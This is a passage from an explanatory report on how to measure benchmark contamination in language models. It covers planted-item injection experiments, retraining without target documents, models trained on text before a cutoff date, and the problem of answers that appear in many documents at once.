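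The removal standard covers direct, derivative and temporal contamination, provided that the target documents include everything that revealed the answer. Distributional contamination is harder to cover, because the experimenter would have to remove so many similar tasks that the model might lose general competence too. The standard does not cover acquired contamination or inflation from choosing among models by their benchmark scores. Three top models on a public leaderboard had scores more than 10 points too high on several benchmarks, and Dekoninck and colleagues suspected such selection. If they were right, there may be no document whose removal would lower those scores.

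## How much a leaked answer adds when it is planted on purpose

If every leaked test item raised a model's score, the presence definition and the removal standard would rarely disagree. Researchers can find out how often that happens by leaking items themselves. In a *controlled injection*, they plant known benchmark items in a training corpus and measure the effect against a clean twin. A full experiment has four steps:

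1. Delete any text in the corpus that already matches the chosen items, so that the planted copies are the only ones.
2. Assign each item at random to a number of copies. Some items get none and serve as the held-out control.
3. Insert the copies at random places and train a model on the result. Train the twin on the same corpus without the insertions.
4. Test both models on all the items.

Random assignment makes the planted and held-out items equally hard on average, so some experimenters skip the twin and compare the two groups within one model. This takes less compute, but it misses any benefit that spreads from the planted items to the held-out ones. Comparing the model with its twin captures that benefit and directly measures dependence, with the planted copies as the target documents.

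### Copies, model size and length of training

In an early experiment with very small models, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. On SQuAD, a reading test, the clean model scored 9.1 out of 100. Planting one copy of the test items' text raised this to 9.8, and planting the answers as well raised it to 11.5. On MMLU every version scored about 23%, no better than guessing. With more than about 10 copies, scores on several benchmarks began to fall, sometimes below the clean model's. A version with 774 million parameters, trained on 19.8 billion tokens with 60 copies of each item, gained only one point on MMLU.

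In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found larger effects and no such decline. They mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks and filtered them, because all the benchmarks contained near-duplicates or questions whose text gave away the answer to another. They then held out 10,000 questions and planted others in the training data between 4 and 144 times. The table shows accuracy for their smallest and largest models, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as *Chinchilla-optimal* after the model that popularized it.

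| Parameters | Held out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

In preliminary runs, a single copy often added one or two points, which was within the margin of error.

Bordt and colleagues then varied model size and training length separately. When every model trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. Longer training reduced the gain. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, but nothing measurable at 15 times that amount. Both models saw 12 copies, so a search of the corpus would have given the same result for each.

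### Later training can erase a leak

The longer runs lost the benefit because the model forgot the planted questions. To show this, Bordt and colleagues put all the copies into one early stretch of training and then continued on clean text. The smallest model still did better on every group of planted questions than on the held-out ones after about 2.5 billion tokens of clean text, the amount it needs to reach the Chinchilla ratio. After five times that amount, even 144 copies made no difference.

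New text was important, because when the model instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, it never completely forgot the planted questions.

They also tested forgetting in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by planting four copies of several benchmarks partway through its training. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. Completing 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain.

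Part of the explanation is *weight decay*, a routine step in training that shrinks every parameter slightly after each update. The share of an early update that directly survives to the end is

> *w* = (1 − γ₁λ)(1 − γ₂λ)…(1 − γₙλ)

where λ is the strength of the decay, γ is the learning rate (the size of each step), and the product covers the *n* steps after the update. Measured forgetting was faster than this formula implies, so Bordt and colleagues treat *w* as a rough upper limit on what remains. By that estimate, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end, and the largest Llama 3 model the first 10%. Nobody retrained either model to check. Early data can also affect a model indirectly, by changing what it learns next.

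A second experiment supports the main result at a larger scale. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla amount. Planting four copies added about 1 point, and planting 144 added 19. In the table above, a model of nearly the same size with much less training gained 16 and 43 points, respectively.

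The researchers mainly wanted to reduce the computing needed for such experiments, so they ran ten in a single training run, including tests of memorization, deliberate sabotage and mathematical reasoning. The planted material replaced 1.8% of the data. They compared the resulting model with the original OLMo-2, which had the same training without the experiments. On 10,000 benchmark questions that had not been planted, the two models scored 55.2% and 55.5%.

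Combining experiments is valid only if none of them changes the outcome of another. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked this by briefly continuing a partly trained model's training on the material for one experiment at a time and measuring the outcomes of all the others. They found no sign of interference among their ten experiments, but the same check did show interference between ordinary benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. A developer could therefore delete every copy of ARC-Challenge from the training data and still report an inflated score on it if the ARC-Easy answers remained.

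### A single copy in a larger model

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) used bigger models and mixed the planted items into much more clean text. It trained pairs of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained only on the clean text. The other was also trained on test questions, book passages, invented biographies and other short texts, each planted between 0 and 256 times. Together, the copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

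In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on PopQA, which tests factual knowledge, and on the commonsense tests HellaSwag and PIQA. The same number of copies generally had less effect in the larger corpus. The 8-billion-parameter model needed fewer copies than the smaller one to memorize an item.

The effect also depended on when the team planted the copies. When they planted all of them in the first quarter of training, the final model did not retain them. Planting them all in the last quarter had a stronger effect than spreading them across the whole run. Bordt and colleagues also found that early leaks fade, but they saw the strongest effect when questions were spread evenly through training, so the worst time for a leak is unclear.

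The gains were mostly limited to the planted questions. On held-out questions, the contaminated models did no better than their twins, apart from small improvements on PopQA and under some settings of HellaSwag. On WinoGrande, whose questions come in near-identical pairs with opposite answers, they did worse. They were less accurate on the partner of a planted question than on questions with no planted partner, presumably because they had memorized the planted question's answer. When Wei and colleagues planted only paraphrases of MMLU questions, the models did no better than chance on the originals.

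The ELLie benchmark, which tests whether a model understands sentences with words left out, shows why a clean twin is worth training. The contaminated models answered more than half of the held-out questions correctly, while their clean twins answered almost none. The team then noticed that many held-out questions shared their first sentence with planted ones. Comparing planted with held-out questions within a contaminated model would therefore have missed most of the gain.

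Facts about people transferred better than answers to exam questions. Models trained on paraphrases of an invented biography could supply details about the person. Given only a name and a list of candidate answers, the 8-billion-parameter model did better after many paraphrases than after the same number of exact copies. Training on paraphrases may be closer to how a model encounters a winning Kaggle method, through several accounts in different words (sometimes called soft contamination).

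Training on a large body of practice problems can also help a model solve new ones. One of the ten experiments in *Train Once, Answer All* planted synthetic school math, which made up 0.09% of the training data. The model got better at new problems of the same kind, including some that needed more steps than any it had trained on. Hubble's result, which concerns scattered test items, therefore should not be generalized to all training data that resembles a test.

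### One copy of a worked solution

Most of these tests require only a choice among short answers, but an ML research agent has to write out a solution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to the agent's in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They used MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, and trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters at the Chinchilla ratio. They planted up to 3,162 copies of the whole test set in the training data, and trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies.

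Their most striking result concerns *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is zero if the model predicts every token with certainty. As a model gets more computing power, its loss tends to follow a curve:

> loss = *E* + *a* / *C*^α

*C* is the amount of computing, *a* and α describe how quickly the loss falls, and *E* is the *irreducible error*, the loss that would remain with unlimited computing. For the clean corpus, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated *E* at 3.594 on the MATH test set, and almost every model that trained on even one copy of the test set had a lower loss. If that estimate is right, one copy improved predictions of the test solutions more than unlimited computing on clean text would. But the estimate extrapolates from five small models, so the exact limit is very uncertain.

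Accuracy barely differed from that of the clean models with up to 10 copies, then jumped to near the maximum at around 100. A single copy clearly affected the loss but added almost no correct answers, so dependence at one copy was close to zero under the document-removal standard, which counts successes. A more capable model might still turn the same partial memory into a correct answer.

A hundred copies is also an extreme leak in a corpus this small. The test set contains about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up about 2% of the largest model's training data and 20% of the smallest's.

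The models had memorized the solutions without learning the mathematics. When the team reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, accuracy fell to the clean models' level of about zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues trained the models further on MATH's separate set of practice problems. Models with few or no planted copies of the test then predicted its solutions better, but models with more than 10 copies predicted them worse. On versions of the test problems with changed numbers, the same training usually helped. The contaminated models were learning something useful while forgetting the memorized solutions, and on the original test the forgetting had the larger effect. A developer who checked only the original test could easily be misled about whether the training had helped.

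### Correcting a score with planted items

A developer who knows which items are in the training data can use them to repair a score. In their 2026 paper, Wei and colleagues call this *spiking*: planting some test items at known rates so that a contamination detector can learn from them. Their best general method makes two estimates for each question. The first is *p*, the probability that the question leaked. It comes from how easily the model predicts the question's least predictable tokens, and the planted items show how to convert that measure into a probability. The second is *c*, the probability that a clean model would have answered correctly, which they estimate from a different language model's confidence in the right answer. The corrected credit for the question is

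> *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *y*

where *y* is 1 if the tested model was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the model answers correctly, the question probably leaked (*p* = 0.8), and a clean model would have had a 40% chance. The question then earns 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 points instead of 1.

Wei and colleagues tried this in the MMLU simulations described earlier, using the larger Hubble models with 30% of the questions leaked. The table shows the typical error relative to the clean twin's score, in percentage points.

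| Leaked questions | No correction | Combined correction |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Chosen at random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Chosen at random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy questions, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard questions, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 15.4 |

The correction works very well when the leaked questions appear many times in the training data and the leak is unrelated to difficulty. When each leaked question appears only once, the correction slightly increases the error, because the detector can barely distinguish those questions from ones the model never saw. When the leaked questions are easy, it makes the score much less accurate, because the estimate of *c* understates how well the clean model would have done on them. A developer would need some idea of which questions leaked before trusting the corrected score over the original.

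Calibrating the leak detector took only about 10 planted items, which didn't have to come from the benchmark itself. In a simpler correction that used only *p*, planting Wikipedia passages reduced the 13.1-point error to 5.5, compared with 4.7 for planting MMLU questions. Estimating *c* took several hundred items, far more than the 75 competitions in MLE-bench. The tests covered only exact copies, so they don't show whether the detector would catch a rewritten notebook.

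### The share planted and the share tested

The 30% in those simulations is easy to misread because people often confuse two figures that *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* separates. The *training injection fraction* is the share of a benchmark's items that the experimenter planted. The *audit exposed fraction* is the share of planted items among those tested later.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions and the experimenter plants 200 of them in the training data, for an injection fraction of 50%. After training, an auditor can choose a test set in which 10% or 90% of the questions were planted, without changing the model. Changing the injection fraction requires a new training run. The planted share of the test set has to equal the injection fraction only when the audit covers the entire benchmark.

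The audited fraction in the spiking simulations was 30%. Wei and colleagues trained one contaminated model and then drew many test sets from its answers. This shows how the error depends on the mix of questions in a test, but not what would happen if a larger part of MMLU had leaked and the model had learned, say, the style of the exam. Similarly, for ML research tasks, the average effect of removing one competition's winning notebook from training won't necessarily predict the effect of removing all 75.

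In its own injections, the paper varied the planted text. Its five pairs of runs started from a model with 160 million parameters, with 200 SQuAD items planted four times each and another 200 held out. The paper measured how much more predictable the planted items became than the held-out ones. It compared this gap with the same gap in the clean run, in units of the clean run's normal variation. The effect was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with the words shuffled.

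The effect was −0.01 for answers planted without their questions. Those items seemed slightly more predictable after training, but the same difference appeared in the clean run, so the planted answers had not caused it. All these figures measure predictability, and the paper does not estimate how many extra correct answers they represent.

### From planted questions to notebooks

Planting a document and removing it would measure the same effect if the rest of the corpus were the same in both cases. But experimenters choose or create conditions in which the planted copy is the only source of its answer. The Hubble team deleted 7,540 documents that matched its planted texts and dropped short test items that already appeared in the corpus. A real corpus that contains a famous Kaggle notebook probably also contains borrowed versions, forum posts and write-ups of the same solution. Adding the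 notebook to a corpus with none of these could raise the medal rate from 20% to 60%, while removing it from a corpus with all of them might lower the rate by only one percentage point.

Jiang and colleagues also tested removal by deleting documents that shared enough text with the benchmarks and retraining GPT-2. Their filtering rules removed from about 3% to more than 20% of all tokens. Scores followed no consistent pattern, and in some cases the model did about as well as before even with more than 30% of tokens removed. This is weak evidence about removing real leaks, since the rules probably caught many harmless documents. It does show that retraining a model can reveal very little if the experimenter removes the wrong documents.

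Timing is another difference, because the forgetting results depend on training with large amounts of clean new text after the leak. A model gets that text if a notebook appears early in pretraining. It has less time to forget material that developers add in mid-training or post-training, as the K2-Horizon team did with Kaggle competitions.

Finally, a notebook is much longer than a test question. Hubble's book passages were 1,000 characters long, and the longest solutions in MATH had 1,949 tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues show why longer texts are harder to reproduce exactly when a model samples each token at random according to its predicted probabilities. If the loss on a memorized text is 0.01 per token, the chance of reproducing 100 tokens exactly is e^(−1), or 37%. For 2,000 tokens it is e^(−20), about two in a billion. But length made almost no difference when the model had trained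 on very many copies and always chose its most likely next token.

An agent can also succeed without reproducing a notebook exactly, because it can run its code, read the error messages and fix what it misremembered. In the earlier medical scan example, it needed to remember only that each patient's scans belong together, which fits in one sentence. None of these experiments planted a notebook, paper or repository and then gave an agent the task described in it.

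## Retraining without the documents

Planting a notebook in a clean corpus shows what it can add when nothing else contains its solution. The direct way to measure how much a real model's success depends on the notebook is *retraining*, which means training the model again from scratch on the same data without the target documents. The experimenter finds the documents in the corpus, deletes them or replaces them with unrelated text of the same length, and repeats every stage of training with the same settings. The experimenter then compares the two models' success rates to measure this dependence.

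In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) trace the idea to statisticians who deleted one data point, refitted a regression and looked at what changed. They consider simplicity the method's biggest strength. It works for any kind of model, whereas the faster methods in their survey rely on strong assumptions, some of which do not hold for deep neural networks. The drawback is that it takes a lot of computing.

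### How many models one removal takes

Training runs differ by chance because their starting parameters and document order are random, and these differences can hide the effect of deleting one training example. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that estimating this effect with a standard error of σ requires training at least on the order of 1/σ² models, so halving the error takes four times as many.

Suppose that identical runs produce agents whose medal rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the experimenter trains *k* models with the target documents and *k* without them, the estimate of dependence has

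> standard error = 10 × √(2/*k*) percentage points

With four models on each side, the error is about 7 points, so eight models in total would be enough to detect a 40-point drop. Detecting a 1-point drop, with an error of half a point, would take 1,600 models. Giving each agent more attempts doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of each model's own medal rate more precise.

The large effects that matter most to a benchmark are therefore the cheapest to measure, but measuring them is still expensive. In the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, the researcher Owain Evans put the cost of training one state-of-the-art model at more than $200 million. Training eight would cost at least $1.6 billion.

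Fixing the random choices does not remove all the variation. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated short stretches of training for OLMo 2, an open model, from the same saved parameters and with the same documents in the same order. The results still differed, which they attribute to how the work is divided among processors. The repeats correctly answered only 78 to 90% of the exam questions that the original run had answered correctly by the end of the same stretch. An experimenter who compared an altered run with the original instead of a repeat would wrongly blame the missing documents for a loss of 10 to 22 points.

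Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, eliminated even this variation. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, four from each of eight random seeds. The four copies from each seed were bit-for-bit identical for the first 199 of 9,536 steps. At step 200, three of them each received a different short passage in one of that step's 256 rows of text, while the fourth kept the ordinary text.

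Fifty steps later, models that had trained on a given fluent passage predicted it better than models that had trained on a different one, for all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. For one passage, they could have detected an effect about two-thirds as large as the early one, so the effect had probably faded. For the other, they could only have detected an effect nearly twice as large as the early one, so the null result is very weak evidence that the effect had faded.

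Replacing that one row, out of about 2.4 million in the whole run, also moved the final parameters 44% as far as changing the seed did. The models' predictions on ordinary text did not detectably differ, but the runs clearly came to differ in more than what they learned from one document. This is another reason to remove a whole set of target documents at once, since a larger effect is easier to distinguish from this drift.

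### Cheaper versions of the test

An experimenter can retrain a much smaller model as a proxy for the large one. This assumes that both models depend on the documents to a similar extent, but Bordt and colleagues found that the same planted copies helped larger models much more. The assumption is even less plausible for ML research tasks, because a small model will rarely win a medal with or without the notebook, so its measured dependence will be near zero. Measuring how well the small model predicts the notebook's text would avoid that problem, but a model may predict the text better without winning more medals.

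A second approach is to repeat only part of training. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced documents in one stretch of OLMo 2's training data and retrained over that stretch, which lasted 500 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model and 150 for the 7-billion-parameter model. This takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for full retraining. It requires saved copies of the model from partway through training and the exact order of the data, which few developers publish. It also assumes that the model learned the material during that stretch, since anything it had already learned from earlier documents remains.

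Continued pretraining trains an existing model on further text. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) used it to test whether facts learned in English carry over to Persian. One run left out the Persian evidence for the chosen facts (8.50% of the Persian tokens), and recall dropped. A control run left out 7.79% of the tokens at random but kept all the evidence, to check whether the smaller corpus had caused the drop. Based on this comparison, the paper attributes the drop to the missing evidence.

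Replacement text can have effects of its own. According to the paper, repeatedly showing the model neutral Persian sentences about the same entities may have weakened what it had learned about them in English. Replacing the Kaggle notebook with a bland description of the competition might therefore lead to a lower medal rate than replacing it with unrelated text.

Changing only the fine-tuning data is cheapest of all, but it is a fair test only if the target documents first appeared there.

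### Facts without their sources

Nadkarni and colleagues began with simple facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They chose facts that the model had learned by the end of a particular stretch of training. They then replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both names in a fact, such as Paris and France, and retrained the model. The replaced documents made up between 0.5% and 4.7% of the stretch. Accuracy fell, but it remained 31 to 67 points above the score from always giving the most common answer.

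They then replaced every document that mentioned either name. The model no longer learned the facts at all, but they had to replace 17 to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the replacement had not simply damaged the model.

Exam questions often have no pair of names to search for, so the team used a keyword search to find the 1,000 documents in the stretch that best matched each question and its answer, and replaced those. The table gives accuracy on questions the model had originally learned during the stretch. Always giving the most common answer would score 25 to 28%.

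| Questions | 1B, same data | 1B, documents replaced | 7B, same data | 7B, documents replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 84.8% | 46.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 65.3% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 89.8% | 48.3% | 80.6% | 50.6% |

Removing the documents picked by a search based on similarity of meaning lowered accuracy less in every case. The measured drop therefore depends on how well the search works, and a weak search will make a model look more independent of its training data than it is. Some of the remaining accuracy may also come from earlier documents, or from several documents that connect the question to the answer only when combined.

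The same choice between a narrow and a broad search arises for a competition. Deleting only the pages that name the competition would probably miss write-ups that describe the solution without naming the competition. Deleting everything about medical imaging would catch most of them but also remove much of what a competent researcher is supposed to know.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) retrained whole models, mainly to check whether influence functions identify the right documents. Their largest models trained on about 5 billion tokens. For every fact the full model had learned, they removed the sentences mentioning both names in the fact, and for less common names they also removed sentences mentioning only one. Accuracy fell by just 3.7 points on 601 facts in one corpus and by 3.2 points on 3,221 facts in Wikipedia.

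Many more answers changed than these averages show. In the Wikipedia experiment, the 3.2-point drop is about 103 facts. But the retrained model got 261 facts wrong that the full model had got right, so it must have got roughly 158 right that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that some gains came from removing competing answers. Without sentences about Warsaw, for example, "Prague" could become the top choice for the capital of the Czech Republic. They trained only one model for each condition, so chance probably explains some of the changes in both directions.

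*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) retrained models without a particular Wikipedia article and tested them on facts found only in that article. The retrained models still gave some of these facts a higher probability than plausible wrong answers, presumably by inferring them from related articles. Under the removal standard, these successes are uncontaminated.

A more drastic intervention keeps every document but replaces the names of people, places and other entities with labels such as PERSON184. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, training pairs of models that differed only in whether their training text had real names. With 1.7 billion parameters and 2.5 billion tokens of training, the ordinary model answered 34.7% of the questions in a factual test called LAMA from memory, and the anonymized model answered 3.9%. When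 the test supplied a passage to read, the anonymized model answered 48.5% and the ordinary model 43.2%.

Recall collapses partly because the procedure also anonymizes the test questions, and no model can say where PERSON184 was born unless the passage gives the answer. The improvement in reading is more informative because it shows that removing knowledge need not damage other skills. A lower score after retraining therefore does not necessarily indicate general damage.

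### Grammar learned from indirect evidence

Research on grammar has shown that models can learn a pattern without any direct examples of it. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" comes before a plural. Models trained on a modest corpus with no such phrases still learned to accept them, helped by related constructions elsewhere in the text. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Patil and colleagues (2024) removed a range of grammatical patterns from an 83-million-word Wikipedia corpus and also concluded that models generalize from indirect evidence.

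Sindlinger and colleagues themselves mostly found the opposite with corpora of up to 5.6 billion tokens. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "I'm not playing anymore" and the ungrammatical "I'm playing anymore", and counted how often the model gave the correct one a higher probability. For words like "anymore", removing all the relevant sentences from the largest corpus reduced accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on two of the other three patterns also fell to about that level or below. The exception was sentences like "There are few cars", which they think their filter failed to remove completely.

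The studies differ mainly in what they removed. Sindlinger and colleagues chose patterns that seemed to depend on specific words or rare kinds of sentence, so few other sentences in the corpus could teach them. The phrase "a beautiful five days", in contrast, has many related phrases. A competition-winning technique could be of either kind. Many documents recommend keeping each patient's scans together, but only one paper might describe a new way to train on noisy sound. The retraining experiment can distinguish these cases only if the filter has removed all the direct examples.

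### Removing a whole topic

A broad filter avoids having to identify each target document, but it may remove much more than the answer. *DETER* (2026) describes models pretrained without medical text, which a classifier had identified in about 20% of the corpus. Fine-tuning the largest model on only about 100,000 tokens from PubMed, a database of medical research, brought its loss on such text down to the level of a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. Some versions also trained the model to predict medical text badly, and undoing that took about 2 million tokens, only 0.010% of its pretraining tokens.

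A hundred thousand tokens can hold very little medical knowledge, so the model probably recovered mainly by adjusting to the vocabulary and style of medical papers. Its lower loss shows that a little later training on a removed topic can change a model noticeably, but not that the model could answer medical questions.

### Models with a cutoff date

Another broad filter removes everything written after a certain date. Evans calls a model trained on the remaining text a *vintage* language model. If the filter works, it removes every later copy, translation and discussion of an answer without anyone having to search for them. Evans suggests training a model on text up to 1989 and testing whether it can reinvent later ideas such as the web, blockchains or the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A model with a 1600 cutoff could try to derive Newton's laws. Researchers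 already know which ideas turned out to be good, so they can use them to grade the model's answers.

For ML research, an experimenter could end the training data at 2016, a year before the transformer appeared, and ask the model to propose new architectures. A current model could then compare the proposals with what researchers later invented. If the vintage model could submit 1,000 ideas and needed only one match, a long list of vague suggestions could pass. A fairer test would limit the number of proposals and require the model to build and test its best one. Even then, success would show only that the model could get to a later architecture from the research of 2016, which already included attention, the transformer's central mechanism.

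Evans also proposes saving money by training in chronological order and then forking the model. A single model trains on documents up to 2021. One copy then continues on documents from 2022 to 2024, while another continues on the older data for the same amount of training. The developer pays for the shared part only once. Evans warns that both models might be slightly worse than usual. The fork would also place all the newer documents at the end of training, where the Hubble team found that leaks have a stronger effect, so the comparison could overstate how much an ordinary model depends on them.

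In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, the largest vintage model they knew of (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a modern twin on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computing.

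One test compared pairs of vintage and modern models on the programming problems in HumanEval. The prompt included a few unrelated Python functions as examples, and the models had 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models did far worse, although they improved slowly with size. Their correct programs were all either a single simple line or a small change to a program in the prompt. In the best example, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

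That result is striking for a model trained on text from before digital computers, and HumanEval's answers certainly were not in its intended corpus. But it is almost no evidence of how much the modern twin depended on leaked HumanEval answers, because the twin had also trained on much other code and the vintage model had trained on none. Levine and colleagues suggest harder tests, such as whether a vintage model can arrive at the helicopter patent of 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained up to 1911 could discover general relativity.

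### Separating lost answers from lost competence

A date cutoff removes general competence along with the answers. An ML agent with a 2016 cutoff would lack the winning notebook for a 2019 competition, but also three years of textbooks, software manuals and papers. If it failed, it would be unclear whether it had needed the notebook or the other material. Levine and colleagues encountered a similar problem on ordinary tests, where removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the knowledge gap between talkie and its twin.

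Old text is also lower in quality because computers transcribe it from scanned pages and make many mistakes. In the talkie team's experiments, training on conventional computer transcriptions was 30% as efficient as training on the same texts transcribed by people, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. A 2016 cutoff would largely avoid this problem because so much of the text was digital from the start.

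The wording of a test also affects scores. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) rewrote everyday HellaSwag questions in the language of an earlier century. Accuracy rose from 36% to 40% for their vintage model, TypewriterLM, and fell from 66% to 54% for Qwen3-4B, a modern one. Part of the gap between the two models on the original test therefore came from unfamiliar wording.

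An experimenter could partly correct for lost competence by also testing both models on competitions that closed before the cutoff. Suppose the modern twin wins medals in 60% of attempts at these older competitions and the vintage model in 50%. Both models trained on the winners' write-ups, so the 10-point gap mostly reflects general competence. On newer competitions, the twin wins medals in 55% of attempts and the vintage model in 20%, a gap of 35 points. Subtracting 10 leaves 25 points as a rough estimate of how much the twin depends on documents about the newer competitions. This estimate is probably too high, since newer competitions are more likely to need newer tools and methods.

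### Later text that gets through

Levine and colleagues describe vintage models as "contamination-free by construction", but keeping later documents out of the training corpus is difficult. They filtered theirs with a classifier that looks for anachronistic phrases, and some later documents evidently still got through. An earlier version of their model, with 7 billion parameters, could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

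TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. To check for leaks of later information, its developers first measured how well it predicted short descriptions of historical events. Its predictions got worse for events near and after the cutoff, as expected. They then asked it about 1,744 events and had a modern model grade the answers. For events after 1913, at most 0.6% of its answers contained correct information beyond what the question had supplied.

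That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the same version gave such information only 20% of the time even for events before 1913, which its corpus probably covered. It also gave the correct year only 6% of the time. A model that recalls so little of its training data would also show few signs of what had leaked. Luo and colleagues similarly point out that only models with decent recall of earlier events can show much leakage.

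They traced two leaks. The model could generate text stating that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version could generate an explanation of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely sources were a series on mineral resources that began in 1882 and a journal of the House of Representatives that began in 1789. The library catalog gave the year each series began, so the filter let in volumes published long after 1913. A cutoff for ML research could fail similarly, for instance if a code repository created in 2015 contained files added in 2020.

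In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) tried to build a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cutoff, using books that carry no publication dates. The first attempt assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty, because his surname is the same character. Most of the resulting corpus dated from before 1644, but it also contained twentieth-century material.

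Liu then had a language model date the books from their titles and first lines, and wrote rules to delete paragraphs with signs that they were written later, such as the reign names of later emperors. A second search for the same signs found almost nothing, but this confirmed only that the rules had been applied. A search for different signs found prefaces from the 1840s, at least four books that appeared to be too late, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

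None of Liu's tests on the finished model revealed this contamination. The main test compared the model's predictions of events before and after the cutoff with those of modern models. It clearly showed that the model had seen little about the period after 1840, but it was not sensitive enough to detect a few late books. Such a test can confirm that a corpus lacks most later text but not that one particular notebook is missing, so the experimenter still has to search the corpus for that notebook.

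### Modern models in post-training

A base model trained on old text still has to learn to follow instructions, and developers often use current models to teach it. Levine and colleagues began by training talkie on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old books. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's responses during further training, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. They acknowledge that this kind of feedback inevitably made talkie's behavior less true to its period. The smaller version started to answer in the style of list-based web articles.

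Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by limiting each training answer to words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, so a modern model was still involved, but it could not add a fact to an answer unless the words were already in the passage. In a comparison on prompts suited to the period, judges preferred the better version of TypewriterLM to GPT-1900, another vintage model, 46.5% of the time. GPT-1900 had learned from answers that modern models wrote without such a restriction, so the restriction apparently did not make TypewriterLM much worse.

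The same rule would be impractical for an ML research agent, which has to learn from long sequences of code, error messages and corrections. Its developers would probably use a stronger model to write those demonstrations or to grade the agent's attempts. If the stronger model had trained on the winning notebook, its demonstrations could teach the agent to keep each patient's scans together, even though the notebook was not in the agent's training data. The experimenter would have to retrain the stronger model without the notebook too, or have the retrained agent grade its own attempts, as the talkie team hopes to do with later vintage models.

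## When the same answer appears in many documents

Deleting the notebook that introduced a winning solution may not remove the solution from a training corpus. Other competitors copy and edit the notebook, creating forks, the winner explains the method on a forum and posts the code in a repository, and a developer may use a model to rewrite any of these as synthetic training text. If a corpus contains one document of each kind, five in all, and any one is enough for an agent to recall the solution, the agent will still win after being retrained without the notebook. The same is true for each of the other four documents. Applied to one document at a time, the removal standard therefore identifies none of the five as contamination, even though the agent recalled its answer from them.

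This is a case of *overdetermination*, in which several causes are each enough to produce an outcome, so removing any one of them doesn't change it. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about such cases, and their proposals lead to different conclusions about the notebook.

### Two fires and one house

Lawyers usually apply the *but-for test*, which counts something as a cause of an injury if the injury would not have occurred without it. The removal standard is the same test applied to training documents. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, illustrate its weakness with two fires that merge and destroy a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so neither is a cause under the but-for test. A few courts accept that result, but many count a fire as a cause if it would have been enough on its own.

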